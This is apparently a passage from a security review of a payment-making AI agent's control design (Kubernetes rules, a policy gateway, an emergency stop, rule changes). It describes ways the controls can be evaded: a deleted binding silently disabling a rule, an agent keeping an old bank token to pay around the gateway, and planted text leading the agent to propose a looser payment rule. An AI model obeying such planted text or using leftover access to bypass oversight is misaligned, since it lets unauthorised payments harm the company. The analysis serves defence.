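Podala Narasimha's sample Kubernetes rule sets `failurePolicy: Fail`, which makes Kubernetes refuse a request if an error prevents it from evaluating the rule. But Kubernetes evaluates the rule only if a separate *binding* puts it into force. If someone deletes the binding, or changes its action from "deny" to "audit", the rule still appears in the configuration but no longer blocks anything.

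Failing closed can also lead to a bypass. If the gateway goes down on a day when 50 invoices are due, somebody may give the agent a temporary direct connection to the bank and forget to remove it. The company can avoid this by agreeing in advance that staff will make urgent payments themselves on the bank's website. The agent could continue with work that has no outside effect, such as sorting invoices.

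A compromised gateway can approve payments that the company's policy forbids. Podala Narasimha limits the damage by repeating some of the gateway's rules in Kubernetes, which enforces them separately. For payments, the company would need a similar limit at the bank, such as a list of approved payees that the gateway can't edit.

The design also includes an emergency stop, which revokes the agent's identity, ends its gateway sessions, cuts off its network access and shuts it down. Podala Narasimha argues that revoking the identity is enough because every route goes through the gateway. If a route around the gateway is open, an agent with an old bank token could still make payments. The company should rehearse the stop, including with the gateway switched off, and then run the probes again.

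### Changes to the rules

The six agencies say that agents must not be able to change their own privileges. An agent may still be able to do so indirectly. In Podala Narasimha's design, agents can propose changes to files in approved code repositories, and a person reviews each proposal. If the gateway's rules are in one of those repositories, planted text could get the agent to propose a looser payment rule, which a hurried reviewer might accept. The company should keep the rules in a repository where the agent can't propose changes.

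People can also weaken the rules by mistake. Rashidi observes that every enforcement mechanism in a survey of 39 papers assumes an honest policy author, and that none deals with errors in the policy. An employee who wants to raise the payment limit from €500 to €600 might enter `600000` cents and allow payments of €6,000. A second person should approve each change, and a test should confirm that the new rules block a fixed set of forbidden payments before they take effect. That set should include a €480 payment to an account that isn't in the supplier register and a payment just above the intended limit.
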